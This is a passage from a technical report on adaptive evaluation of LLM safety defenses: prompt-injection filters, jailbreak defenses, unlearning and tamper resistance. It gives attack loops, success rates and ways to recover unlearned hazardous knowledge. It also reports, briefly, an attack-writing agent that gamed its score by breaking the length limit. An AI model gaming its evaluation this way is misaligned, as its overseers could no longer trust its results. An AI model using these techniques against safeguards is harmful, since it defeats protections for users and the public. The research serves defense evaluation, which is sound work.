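An attack's objective can also be wrong. The attack maximizes a score that is supposed to track success, but Tramèr and colleagues found many evaluations where it didn't. Even an optimizer guaranteed to find the highest-scoring input could have returned one that did not fool the classifier, so more computing power does not fix this fault.

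### A common attack loop for language models

Most designers of language model defenses did not adopt even the imperfect practice of 2020. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., released in October 2025 and published at USENIX Security 2026) describes evaluations of these defenses as worse than those for image classifiers a decade earlier. Designers either reused a fixed list of old attacks or ran a generic algorithm such as GCG with little compute. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of attacks on AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools), likewise found that most defenses for agents had been tested only against static attacks.

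Nasr and colleagues describe their attacks as versions of one loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores them by how the defended system responds, selects the most promising, and updates the method for producing the next batch. The three automated versions differ mainly in how they propose and update:

- The gradient version is GCG, which Nasr and colleagues used only against RPO. They consider such attacks still unreliable on language models.
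- The reinforcement learning version trains an attacking model. The model makes five attempts in a session, seeing the response and score after each, and training across many sessions makes successful strategies more likely. It also receives the methods section of the paper that proposed the defense.
- The search version works like selective breeding. One language model rewrites earlier attempts, another grades the results from 1 to 10, and the program keeps a varied pool of the best. A plain record of success or failure would be a poor guide, because early attempts all fail and look equally bad.

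The researchers chose the version of the attack they expected to work best against each defense. A fourth version used human attackers, who broke every scenario in a competition.

The score can misdirect these attacks, as it did the attacks on image classifiers. StruQ, a defense that trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, is supposed to stop injected text from making the model print a chosen phrase. The attacking model raised its score by repeating the phrase many times, since language models tend to continue a repetition. A higher score obtained this way is little evidence about StruQ's security, and the fifth step is meant to catch this kind of false success.

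### Results by kind of defense

Nasr and colleagues tested most of the injection defenses against the search attack in 80 scenarios on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant handles simulated office and travel tasks while reading material that an attacker has planted. AgentDojo includes its own fixed attack text, so the search attack can be compared with a fixed attack on the same system. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, mainly with Google's Gemini-2.5 Pro as the assistant's model, and the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the assistant completed.

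| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini | Search attack, Gemini | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
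| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues report success rates against these defenses as low as 1% for the fixed attack and above 95% for the search attack. The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. Without Spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded on that model only 5% of the time. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely affected even the fixed attack.

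GPT-5 Mini is an exception to the general collapse. The fixed attack never worked on it, with or without a defense, so a static test could not have distinguished a useful defense from a useless one. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time without a defense and 47% of the time with Spotlighting. Chance in the choice of scenarios probably doesn't explain a gap this large, although results also vary a lot between runs of the search. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise the success rate on this model too.

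The second family of defenses trains the model on examples of attacks. One of them, MetaSecAlign, is a modified version of Meta's open model Llama-3.3 70B, so it can be compared with the original to see what the training achieved. Its designers reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attack. In Nasr and colleagues' own runs, the training reduced that attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but reduced the adaptive search attack's only from 100% to 96%.

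The reinforcement learning attack succeeded in every case tested against StruQ and reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench against Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defense. Nasr and colleagues compare the defenses' failures to early attempts to train image classifiers on a fixed collection of attacks. Training classifiers on attacks helped only when it generated new ones against the current model at every stage.

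The third family is filters on the model's input or output. The search attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of them on Gemini and 71% of the time against PIGuard, but with PIGuard the assistant completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a filter. The attacker received each filter's verdict and confidence score as feedback, which a real attacker might not see. Many successful injections looked like routine office notices, and a filter strict enough to stop them would also block many real notices.

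The fixed attack succeeded 26% of the time against PromptGuard and 28% against Model Armor, compared with 30% with no defense. This was enough to show, without an adaptive attack, that the two defenses added little here.

The last family relies on information that the attacker supposedly lacks. Data Sentinel has a separate model repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text must have distracted it, so the system rejects the text. The designers tested it against some adaptive attacks and GCG, and reported that it missed almost none. Nasr and colleagues followed the designers' protocol on two tasks, judging a text's sentiment and spotting spam. The attacker tries to make the target model do one when the user asked for the other. The attacking model learned to redefine the requested task instead of telling the target model to abandon it.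 It got past the detector every time, and the target model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as without a defense.

### How much knowledge of the defense adds

MELON, the other defense in this family, allows a rare comparison between an informed attacker and an uninformed one. It runs the assistant twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize whatever the tools returned. If the assistant tries to send the same email in both runs, the instruction must have come from the planted text, not the user, so MELON raises an alarm.

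On Llama-3.3 70B, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded against MELON 23% of the time. Nasr and colleagues' search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defense. By chance, it found injections that worked in the real run but had no effect in the summarizing run. When they gave it full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, it soon began writing injections designed to behave differently in the two runs, and succeeded 95% of the time.

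Feedback and persistence therefore account for 53 percentage points of the increase over the fixed attack, and knowledge of the design accounts for another 19. Even if MELON's designer kept its workings secret, a persistent attacker with feedback would probably still succeed most of the time. But knowing the design eliminated about four fifths of the attack's remaining failures, so a tester who doesn't study the defense could report a success rate that is much too low. The comparison covers one defense on one model, and the split could be quite different for a defense that an attacker is unlikely to bypass by luck.

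### Matching an attack to each of eight agent defenses

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) followed the third step more literally. They built eight common defenses into agents based on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and chose an attack to suit each defense. The attacker had white-box access to everything. In each of 100 test cases, an attack succeeded if the agent took the harmful action, such as transferring money.

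Most of the attacks were versions of GCG, which produces strings of gibberish. For a defense that screens tool outputs with a detector, they gave the search two goals at once and minimized

L = α · L_attack + (1 − α) · L_detect,

where L_attack is low when the agent is likely to take the harmful action, L_detect is low when the detector is likely to see nothing wrong, and α sets the balance. One of the detectors was Protect AI's, which Nasr and colleagues later attacked by other means. It caught 61% of the original injections but only 1% of the adapted ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

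Another filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, so it is good at stopping gibberish. The attack used against it, AutoDAN, writes more natural sentences. Paraphrasing rewords incoming text to break up adversarial strings, so attacking it required a string that would still work after the rewording.

Every adapted attack succeeded more than half the time. Without any defense or added string, the original injections had succeeded 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. Zhan and colleagues also measured what adapting the attack contributed, by running strings optimized against the undefended agent:

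| Defense | Agent | String made for the undefended agent | String made for the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable-text filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Improbable-text filter | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

Both columns come from optimized attacks, so the difference between them is due to the attack's design, not simply to the use of an optimizer. When Zhan and colleagues tried every attack on every defense, the attack made for a defense usually worked best against it. But most real attackers don't have the weights of both the agent and its filter. The researchers also tested each defense alone, although companies often combine several, and didn't measure how much the defenses interfered with ordinary work.

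### Objections

Adaptive attacks are hard to standardize. A fixed list of attacks tests every defense in the same way, whereas an adaptive attack on one defense may come from a better attacker than the attack on another. Nasr and colleagues caution that their success rates are not necessarily comparable across defenses. Tramèr and colleagues went further, arguing that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen of the defenses they examined.

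That now looks too strong. A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) introduced a program that builds an attack for each defense from reusable parts. On 24 image defenses, it did clearly better than AutoAttack, the standard fixed collection of attacks, against 10 and about as well or better against the other 14. For language models, *AutoDojo* (2026) packages adaptive injection attacks as a benchmark. It was tested on five defenses that kept the success rate of static attacks close to zero on an agent using GPT-4o-mini. The adaptive attacks succeeded against every defense except Progent, which limits what an agent's tools are allowed to do.

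These tools standardize how an attack is developed but leave its content open. Designers may still tailor their defenses to the tool, so a good result on *AutoDojo* is better treated as a minimum requirement than as proof of robustness. Nasr and colleagues say the same of their own automated attacks.

Authors also have little reason to break their own defenses, since a successful attack could keep their paper from being published. Outsiders have little reason to attack a single defense either. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers typically don't consider breaking one defense to be a contribution, so attack papers tend to cover eight or more. A weak defense may therefore go unchallenged until someone attacks it along with several others.

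Nasr and colleagues reply that designers are often in the best position to find the weaknesses, and ask them to spend some time attacking the defense by hand and to make it easy for others to do so. Some designers now make a serious attempt. *RATION* (2026), which proposes a system for controlling what agents may access, gave its attackers a description of the defense and up to 200 runs per task. It did not attack the competing defenses in the same way, and acknowledges that the comparison may understate their vulnerability. Without that caveat, a reader could take the comparison at face value, or penalize *RATION* for facing the harder test. A conference could require the first step, a frozen and runnable release, without judging anyone's motives. The 2020 results suggest that incentives aren't the whole problem, because nearly all of those designers had tried to attack their own defenses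 but had not done it well enough.

The objection from hindsight is stronger. The search attack used Gemini-2.5 Pro to write its candidates, and the designers of Spotlighting had no comparable model in early 2024. The reinforcement learning attack depended on an algorithm from 2024. But the basic idea was older, since PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly refines a jailbreak against another, dates from 2023. Nasr and colleagues also noticed no strategies new to the literature among their successful injections. Against Spotlighting on Gemini, the median successful search took only 14 queries, though an older model would have written worse candidates and might have needed many more.

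Zhan and colleagues' results are better evidence on timing. GCG, AutoDAN and the method they used against paraphrasing were all public in 2023, so a tester in early 2024 could have run much the same attacks on a small open model. A successful attack on such a model is enough to refute a general claim about a defense, though not a claim about a particular commercial assistant.

### AI agents that devise the attacks

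If AI agents could attack defenses, the evaluation would take less skill and less of the authors' time. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether they can. An agent receives a paper proposing an image defense and the defense's code, and must write a program that produces images the defended classifier gets wrong. The benchmark has 51 defense implementations from real research projects and 24 that Google's researchers rewrote for a self-study course.

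The first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, reports that the best agent on the course exercises broke 75% of them but only 13% of the real defenses. Another agent broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defenses. In the later conference version, several agents combined broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defenses. The newer model Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses, more than twice as many as Claude Sonnet 3.5, although the two did about equally well on the exercises.

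The exercises implement real published defenses in tidy code, so the difference between the two sets suggests that much of the difficulty lay in understanding messy research software. This is one more reason to require a clean release. These results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do considerably better. Even a successful attack in this benchmark doesn't settle whether the defense works, since the benchmark's builders may have run some defenses with poor settings.

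*Claudini* (2026) gives agents a narrower job. They start with more than 30 published attack algorithms of the GCG type, write a new one, test it within a fixed computing budget, and repeat. One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agents developed their algorithms on a single harmful request. The best new algorithm then got the classifier to pass 80% of 40 requests the agents had not seen, compared with 47.5% for the best existing algorithm. It came from the second of two independent runs, and the best algorithm from the first run worked quite differently and reached 75%.

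In another experiment, the agents developed their algorithms on unrelated models, with the task of forcing a model to output random text. The best of these algorithms then succeeded in all 50 injection tests against the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, which required making it print one particular word. The best older algorithm reached a success rate of 82% after extensive automatic tuning.

The agents mostly recombined known ideas and adjusted settings. They did much worse when they started with GCG alone instead of the full library. In one run, an agent that had run out of real improvements began exceeding the allowed length of the attack string and searching for lucky random starting points. Its score on the development request improved, but the gain did not carry over to unseen requests. Anyone who uses agents for this work therefore has to withhold some test cases from them, for the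 same reason that the designer has to freeze the defense.

*Claudini* proposes that any new defense should at least have to survive such agents. That seems reasonable for defenses on open models, where the agents can use gradients. This test would not replace the second step, however, because the agents in *Claudini* improved a general-purpose optimizer and did not look for the flaw in a particular design. Such an optimizer might never find the difference between MELON's two runs. *AutoAdvExBench* requires something closer to analyzing a particular defense for flaws, though only for image classifiers.

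### Jailbreak and injection defenses that would have been flagged

MetaSecAlign and Data Sentinel are the strongest cases, and both count as demonstrated. Nasr and colleagues attacked each defense on a benchmark its designers had used. Both defenses date from 2025, so hindsight about tools hardly matters. The tuned older algorithms in *Claudini* support the verdict on MetaSecAlign, using a different attack and a simpler goal. The evidence from the gradient attack on RPO is nearly as strong, for the reasons given earlier.

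MELON and PIGuard also appeared in 2025, and their designers also tested them on AgentDojo. On Gemini, an adaptive attack raised the attack success rate from 0% to 89% against MELON and 71% against PIGuard, so the near-zero rates on the benchmark's fixed attack were misleading. PIGuard still stops some attacks that would otherwise succeed, but its users have to accept a loss of ordinary work.

The verdicts on StruQ and Circuit Breakers are inferred. The attacks succeeded every time, but they relied on a training algorithm from the same year as the defenses, and nobody has shown that an attacker with slightly older tools would have done as well. The verdict on Spotlighting is also inferred, because AgentDojo didn't exist when Spotlighting came out and the later test changed both the benchmark and the attack. The verdict on Prompt Sandwiching has more support. Zhan and colleagues broke a version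 of it using methods from 2023, but they used a small model and had full access to its weights.

Two teams broke Protect AI's detector with different methods, one of them built from 2023 techniques, so the inference is fairly strong. PromptGuard and Model Armor are harder to judge. They did not stop the search attack, but whether that contradicts their makers' claims depends on how much protection the makers promised. A static test on Gemini would already have raised that question.

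## Giving the tester the weights of an unlearned model

Claims about jailbreak and injection defenses concern a system's behavior, so a tester can refute them with text alone. A tester who has an unlearned model's weights can also check whether it still holds the knowledge it was meant to lose by retraining it, reading its activations, or changing those activations while it runs. Researchers have done all of this to models unlearned with RMU and with NPO, a general-purpose unlearning method.

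### How RMU and NPO change a model

RMU retrains only a few of the model's lower layers. On text from the forget set, training pulls their activations toward a fixed noise vector. Łucki and colleagues write the loss for one text as

L_forget = average over tokens t of ‖M(t) − c·u‖²,

where a token is a word or part of a word, M(t) is the activation at that token, u is the noise vector and c sets the size of the noise. Keywords easily set off the noise, which then lasts for the rest of the text and makes the model write gibberish. Individual facts do not appear in this loss, and the layers above the retrained ones keep their old weights. A model can therefore do very well on the loss while still storing every fact it had.

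NPO comes from *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) and works on answers instead of activations. It is a repair of gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set and easily wrecks the whole model. For an unwanted answer, let r be the probability that the new model gives it, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimizes the average of

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β),

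where β is a positive constant. The force pushing down the answer's log-probability works out to 2r^β / (1 + r^β). It equals 1 at the start, as in gradient ascent, and shrinks toward 0 as the answer becomes unlikely, so training eases off before it does much damage elsewhere. This wasn't enough for a subject as broad as biology. Łucki and colleagues' first NPO models collapsed, and they had to add a term that rewards good answers on the retain set.

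The NPO loss falls if the model loses the knowledge, but it also falls if the model learns to withhold it.

### What a score near chance shows

The WMDP questions, each with four possible answers, cover precursors, neighbors and components of dangerous knowledge. The final version Li and colleagues published has 3,668 questions, 1,273 of them about biology. To check that the questions are a fair proxy for dangerous knowledge, they also tested models on 122 biology questions they had held back as too sensitive. Models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, before and after unlearning.

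Li and colleagues reasoned that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. That is reasonable for an unmodified model, but much less so for one trained to fail. The test takes whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability under the model. If noise has swamped the activations, that letter will be close to random, even if the model could answer every question without the noise. A score near 25% is therefore expected whether the knowledge has been removed or only masked by noise.

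In the original results on Zephyr-7B, the first version of the method barely changed accuracy on college biology, from 65.3% to 64.6%, but cut accuracy on introductory virology from 52.4% to 22.9%. Li and colleagues described this as unlearning too much. It is also what one would expect from a model that breaks down whenever viruses come up, so the scores hint at that explanation but can't confirm it.

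They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from the model's activations, on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. The probe did only slightly better than chance at every layer, and they concluded that their method does more than hide the information superficially.

### Five attacks on the same models

Łucki and colleagues used the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released and trained an NPO version themselves. For comparison, they used DPO, a standard safety-training method, to train a third version to refuse questions on the same topics. If unlearning removes knowledge and refusal training only hides it, the knowledge should be much harder to recover from the unlearned models than from the DPO version.

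They assumed an attacker with full access to the weights and to the original model, and tried five kinds of attack. The first reads the answer from the intermediate layers. The second fine-tunes the model, or trains it a little further. The third finds the average difference at each layer between the original and unlearned models' activations on hazardous questions, and removes that direction from the activations while the model runs. The fourth uses their version of GCG, adapted to injected noise, to search for one text to place before any question. The fifth deletes weights that seem to suppress the answers, 0.9% of the total for RMU and 2.0% for NPO.

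| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 unrelated examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing directions | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Adapted GCG | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

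The original model scored 64.4%. A convenient measure of an attack is the share of the lost accuracy that it recovers. For RMU and ten unrelated examples, this is

(61.6 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9) = 31.7 / 34.5 ≈ 92%.

Removing directions recovered all of the lost performance. The resulting score was 0.3 points above the original, but this difference is within the sampling error, which is more than a point on 1,273 questions. Adapted GCG and deleting weights each recovered about 70%.

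The same ten-example attack recovered about 80% of the loss from refusal training and 66% of the loss from NPO. RMU was therefore easier to undo than the ordinary safety training it was supposed to improve on. NPO held up better, which Łucki and colleagues took as a sign of deeper unlearning. But NPO also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by six points, so some of the lost biology knowledge may reflect general damage. With 1,000 unrelated examples, all three models recovered fully.

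These scores are better evidence about the model than about what an attacker gains. Some texts that GCG found raised the quiz score while the model still wrote gibberish. Others made RMU's model write normally again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

### Why reading the activations found almost nothing

Access to the weights alone isn't enough. Reading the intermediate layers gave 31.8% accuracy for RMU at the best layer, recovering less than 6% of the lost accuracy. A tester who stopped there would have passed RMU, much as Li and colleagues did after their linear probes failed.

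The likely reason is that the noise enters in the lower layers. In the original model, the right answer becomes readable at layer 19. In the RMU model, the knowledge is still in the weights, but the later layers never receive the input they need to look the answer up, so it doesn't appear anywhere in the activations. Deeb and Roger note that, in general, probes can find information in the activations but aren't powerful enough to find it in the weights.

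A reader can find more after refusal training, 48.2%, presumably because the model still computes the answer before refusing. RMU is the best of the three methods when judged by reading alone, but the worst when judged by removing directions.

Even an attack that intervenes on the model may recover only part of the knowledge that remains. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, removed a single direction from all layers of an RMU model. Łucki and colleagues report that this brings accuracy to 54.2%, recovering about 70% of what was lost. Arditi and Chughtai suggested that RMU has a shallow mechanism, which floods the activations with "junk", and a deeper one that keeps some knowledge inaccessible even after the junk is removed. Łucki and colleagues allowed a different direction at each layer and recovered all the lost accuracy, so the apparent deeper mechanism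 may have been junk that removing a single direction left behind.

Which direction the tester looks for also matters. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, an undated forum post, describes a search for a direction that controls refusal in models from six unlearning methods. Only the model from a variant of RMU had a clean refusal direction. A tester who assumed that every unlearned model refuses would have had no clean refusal direction to remove from the others.

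### Separating recovery from new learning

Fine-tuning is probably the most useful of these attacks, since it takes little compute and the tester doesn't need to understand how the unlearning works. Its results are also the easiest to misread, because fine-tuning can teach the model the removed knowledge again instead of revealing that it was never removed. Several controls address this problem.

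The simplest control is to train on unrelated data. Łucki and colleagues' ten examples came from the biology retain set, which Li and colleagues built from general papers, excluding the hazardous topics. Ten such examples can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions on other subjects. The control weakens as the number of examples grows, so Łucki and colleagues also used Wikipedia text, which overlaps even less with the questions.

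Testing general ability before and after the attack is another control. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a case where gradient ascent had wrecked Zephyr-7B. Fine-tuning then partly repaired the model, raising its general accuracy from 26% to 55%, so the 16.5-point rise in accuracy on the removed material is not good evidence of recovered knowledge. Such a repair can't explain RMU's recovery, because its MMLU score was close to normal all along.

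Deeb and Roger use the strictest control, which is to split the removed facts into five parts, train the model on four parts of 157 facts each, and test it on the fifth. The training undoes any general suppression the model has learned, without supplying the answers being tested. They unlearn the facts as plain statements and test them with multiple-choice questions, so that a model can't pass by forgetting the facts in only one format.

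Finding independent facts takes most of the effort. Dates of twentieth-century events work well, but WMDP doesn't, because many of its questions repeat a fact or test the same skill. A deliberately aggressive filter for such overlap left only 785 of its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three methods: RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent with a retain term), and training on random incorrect answers. When unlearning had reduced general accuracy by no more than 5%, the attack recovered at least 88% of the accuracy on facts from the model's original training for all three methods. This figure isn't comparable with the 92% above because Deeb and Roger divide the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, without subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing. If the original model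 scored 70%, a model that guessed with 25% accuracy would score 25/70, or 36%, on their measure, and a model that scored 88% on it would have recovered about 81% of the gap between guessing and the original.

Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even with RMU turned up until general accuracy fell to 25%, accuracy on the supposedly forgotten dates was still high after retraining, so the unlearning had ruined the model without removing the dates.

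Two further experiments check the test itself. The first retrained a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays. Its best score on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, not far above guessing, so the retraining itself taught little. The second taught a model the birthdays, removed them with gradient difference or training on incorrect answers, and then retrained the model. Recovery stayed below 35% on the paper's measure, close to what guessing would give. An unlearning method can therefore pass the test, at least for facts that a model learned in a short extra round of training. Many unlearning benchmarks use facts of this kind, so they may make a method look better than it is.

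An early draft of the paper reported the opposite result for the birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that some names appeared more than once with different dates, so the facts were not fully independent. When they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for those two methods.

Their test can still miss hidden knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering four fifths of the facts might not uncover the rest. To check this, they built a model that concealed some birthdays while still giving others. Retraining raised its accuracy on the concealed ones from 35% to 83%, but they caution that natural cases may differ. The test also can't cover skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent parts.

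The test takes a moderate amount of computing. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates and two choices of held-out part, or twelve training runs for each unlearned model. For a commercial developer, letting an outsider handle the weights is probably a bigger obstacle than the computing.

### Eight unlearning methods against eleven attacks

RMU could have been an unusually weak method. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the biology questions. They ran five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with activations or weights. The table leaves out TAR and RepNoise, which were designed to resist retraining. The last column gives a conversation rating out of 1.

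| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

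Representation rerouting, the technique behind the jailbreak defense Circuit Breakers, had the best balance of forgetting and general ability. Five prompt attacks together gained only two points against it, but tampering with the model reversed about 90% of the forgetting. A tester limited to prompts would have ranked it first and missed this weakness.

Fine-tuning was the most effective attack overall, and Che and colleagues report that it could undo the best current methods within 16 training steps. Their control is weaker than Deeb and Roger's. The strongest attacks fine-tuned the model on biology papers, some of them from the forget set itself, so they could have taught it part of the material. The original model gained only a point from tampering, but it already knew the subject, and a model that had truly lost it might have gained more. Sixteen steps are probably too few to teach that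 much biology, but running the same attacks on a model that had never learned the subject would have settled the question.

Standard prompt attacks in one study recovered only 18% of RMU's loss, compared with 70% for the adapted GCG in the other. The two studies used different base models, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a tester who relied on standard prompt attacks would have judged RMU much more robust than one who used the adapted GCG.

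### Evaluations of newer methods

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, that retraining an unlearned model on loosely related text, such as public medical articles, could lead it to output harmful knowledge again. In tests reported in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), none of several well-known unlearning methods prevented relearning once the attacker had tried enough learning rates. The attacker trained the model on 1,020 biology questions from WMDP and tested it on 255 others. The two sets share no questions, but their content overlaps, as Deeb and Roger had found. The original model scored 51%, and the attack could continue until the unlearned model passed 60%, so some of the knowledge it gained may have been new rather than recovered.

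*TRIAGE* reports that, on three of the models it covers, the methods that looked best before the attack allowed the most unlearned knowledge to be recovered afterward. If this holds generally, ranking methods by quiz score would mislead anyone choosing one that has to last.

NPO's unlearning now looks shallower than it first did. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that after NPO was applied to Zephyr-7B, three passes over a few forget-set samples raised accuracy on the biology questions from 26% to 51%, and accuracy reached 63% when the attacker had 60 samples. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), suggests this happens because NPO leaves the model in a sharp minimum of the loss, where a small change to the weights is enough to reverse the unlearning. The survey still ranks Łucki and colleagues' study as the most comprehensive adversarial evaluation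 of unlearning.

Some newer designs do better in their own papers. With an addition called BECON, the NPO model in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* reached only 36% after training on the same 60 samples. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes another addition, MCU, and tests it with Deeb and Roger's attack. It compares models that had forgotten the same amount before the attack, which is a useful precaution because a method that forgets less leaves less for retraining to recover. MCU consistently lowered the accuracy after retraining. In both cases the designers ran the attack themselves, and an outsider who studied the design might recover more of the forgotten knowledge.

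### The objection that RMU was for black-box use

Li and colleagues proposed RMU for models whose weights stay private, and disclosed that fine-tuning undoes it. Those caveats don't protect the claim that the model lacks the knowledge, but they do matter for the claim that jailbreaks will fail.

An attack on the weights is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. Che and colleagues found that the success of tampering attacks predicted the success of prompt attacks across their models, and that fine-tuning usually succeeded more than the best prompt attack. They recommend using fine-tuning results as a conservative estimate of the risk from prompts. The estimate can be very conservative, as representation rerouting shows. A company whose customers can only send text might reasonably accept a model on which prompt attacks gain two points and retraining gains forty. Deeb and Roger concede that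 safety may require only that the information be hard enough to reach.

RMU doesn't benefit much from this defense, because prompts work against it too. Łucki and colleagues needed the weights to find their texts, but using one requires only a prompt, and attackers have also got past RMU by hand. Automated search without gradients has been less successful against unlearning. *REBEL* (2026) describes a program that evolves prompts over many rounds. The program extracted information from an RMU model in 16.5% of cases on a benchmark about invented authors. On WMDP, it raised the score against gradient difference, the most resistant method, from 24% to 31%, a small gain on a test where guessing gives 25%.

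How much Li and colleagues had already disclosed is less clear than it seems, because they contradict themselves about the data used in their own fine-tuning experiment. They say in the text that they trained on the cybersecurity retain set, which consists of material on subjects such as databases and operating systems, but in the caption to the results they say it was the forget set. If they used the retain set, they had shown in March 2024 that largely unrelated text brings the knowledge back, but had not drawn that conclusion. The model may instead have learned the material again if they used the forget set.

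### Verdicts on the unlearning methods

This report flags RMU. The verdict is demonstrated for the claim that the model lacks the knowledge, but still only inferred for resistance to jailbreaks. Łucki and colleagues took the model that Li and colleagues had released, trained it briefly on unrelated text, and gave it the same kind of quiz. The training technique dates from 2021, and by 2023 other researchers had shown that harmless examples could undo safety training. The weakness in open models had already been disclosed.

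NPO's inventors offered it as a general method, and Łucki and colleagues later applied it to hazardous biology. The recovery of that knowledge from unrelated examples would contradict a claim that NPO removes it, but this inference concerns only that use and does not refute the original paper's claim.

Deeb and Roger's results show that most of the facts from original training survived both gradient difference and training on incorrect answers. The verdict on each method is an inference, because the tests used new data and models. Testing on the invented birthdays would not have flagged either method.

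The evidence against ELM, representation rerouting, PB&J and the adversarially trained RMU comes from Che and colleagues' own versions of the methods, and the attacks may have taught the models some biology. The verdict on these four methods is therefore inferred, and weaker than the one on gradient difference. BECON and MCU have not been flagged so far.

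## Repeating and varying the fine-tuning attack on tamper-resistant models

The RepNoise and TAR papers claim that their safeguards can survive fine-tuning in models whose weights anyone can download. Li and colleagues made no such claim for RMU. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them or filter what people send to the model, so a safeguard built into the weights is almost its only protection. To test such a safeguard, an evaluator fine-tunes the model to be harmful and measures the result. Every such attack involves many small choices, including the order of the training examples, and a defense may survive only because of one of them.

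### What RepNoise and TAR claim

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, argue that ordinary safety training leaves a model's harmful abilities in place and only steers around them. RepNoise tries to remove the abilities themselves. It minimizes

L = L_harmless − β · L_harmful + α · L_noise,

where L_harmless and L_harmful are the model's errors in predicting harmless and harmful text, and L_noise measures how far its activations on harmful text are from random noise. The constants α and β set the weight of each part.

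Rosati et al. applied the RepNoise defense to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from Meta, and then attacked it by fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers. They tried three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. A classifier scored the model's replies from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, but with RepNoise it never exceeded 0.13. When they left the noise term out of RepNoise, the strongest attacks raised the score to 0.77. They reported that high learning rates can still defeat RepNoise.

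TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, rehearses the attack during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used it mainly to keep models from recovering knowledge about weapons. They start with a safeguard much like RMU, which scrambles the activations on the forget set, and then repeat three steps 750 times:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
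2. Measure how well the safeguard has held up in the attacked copy.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would do worse, while preserving its performance on the retain set.

In symbols, TAR minimizes

λ₁ · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ),

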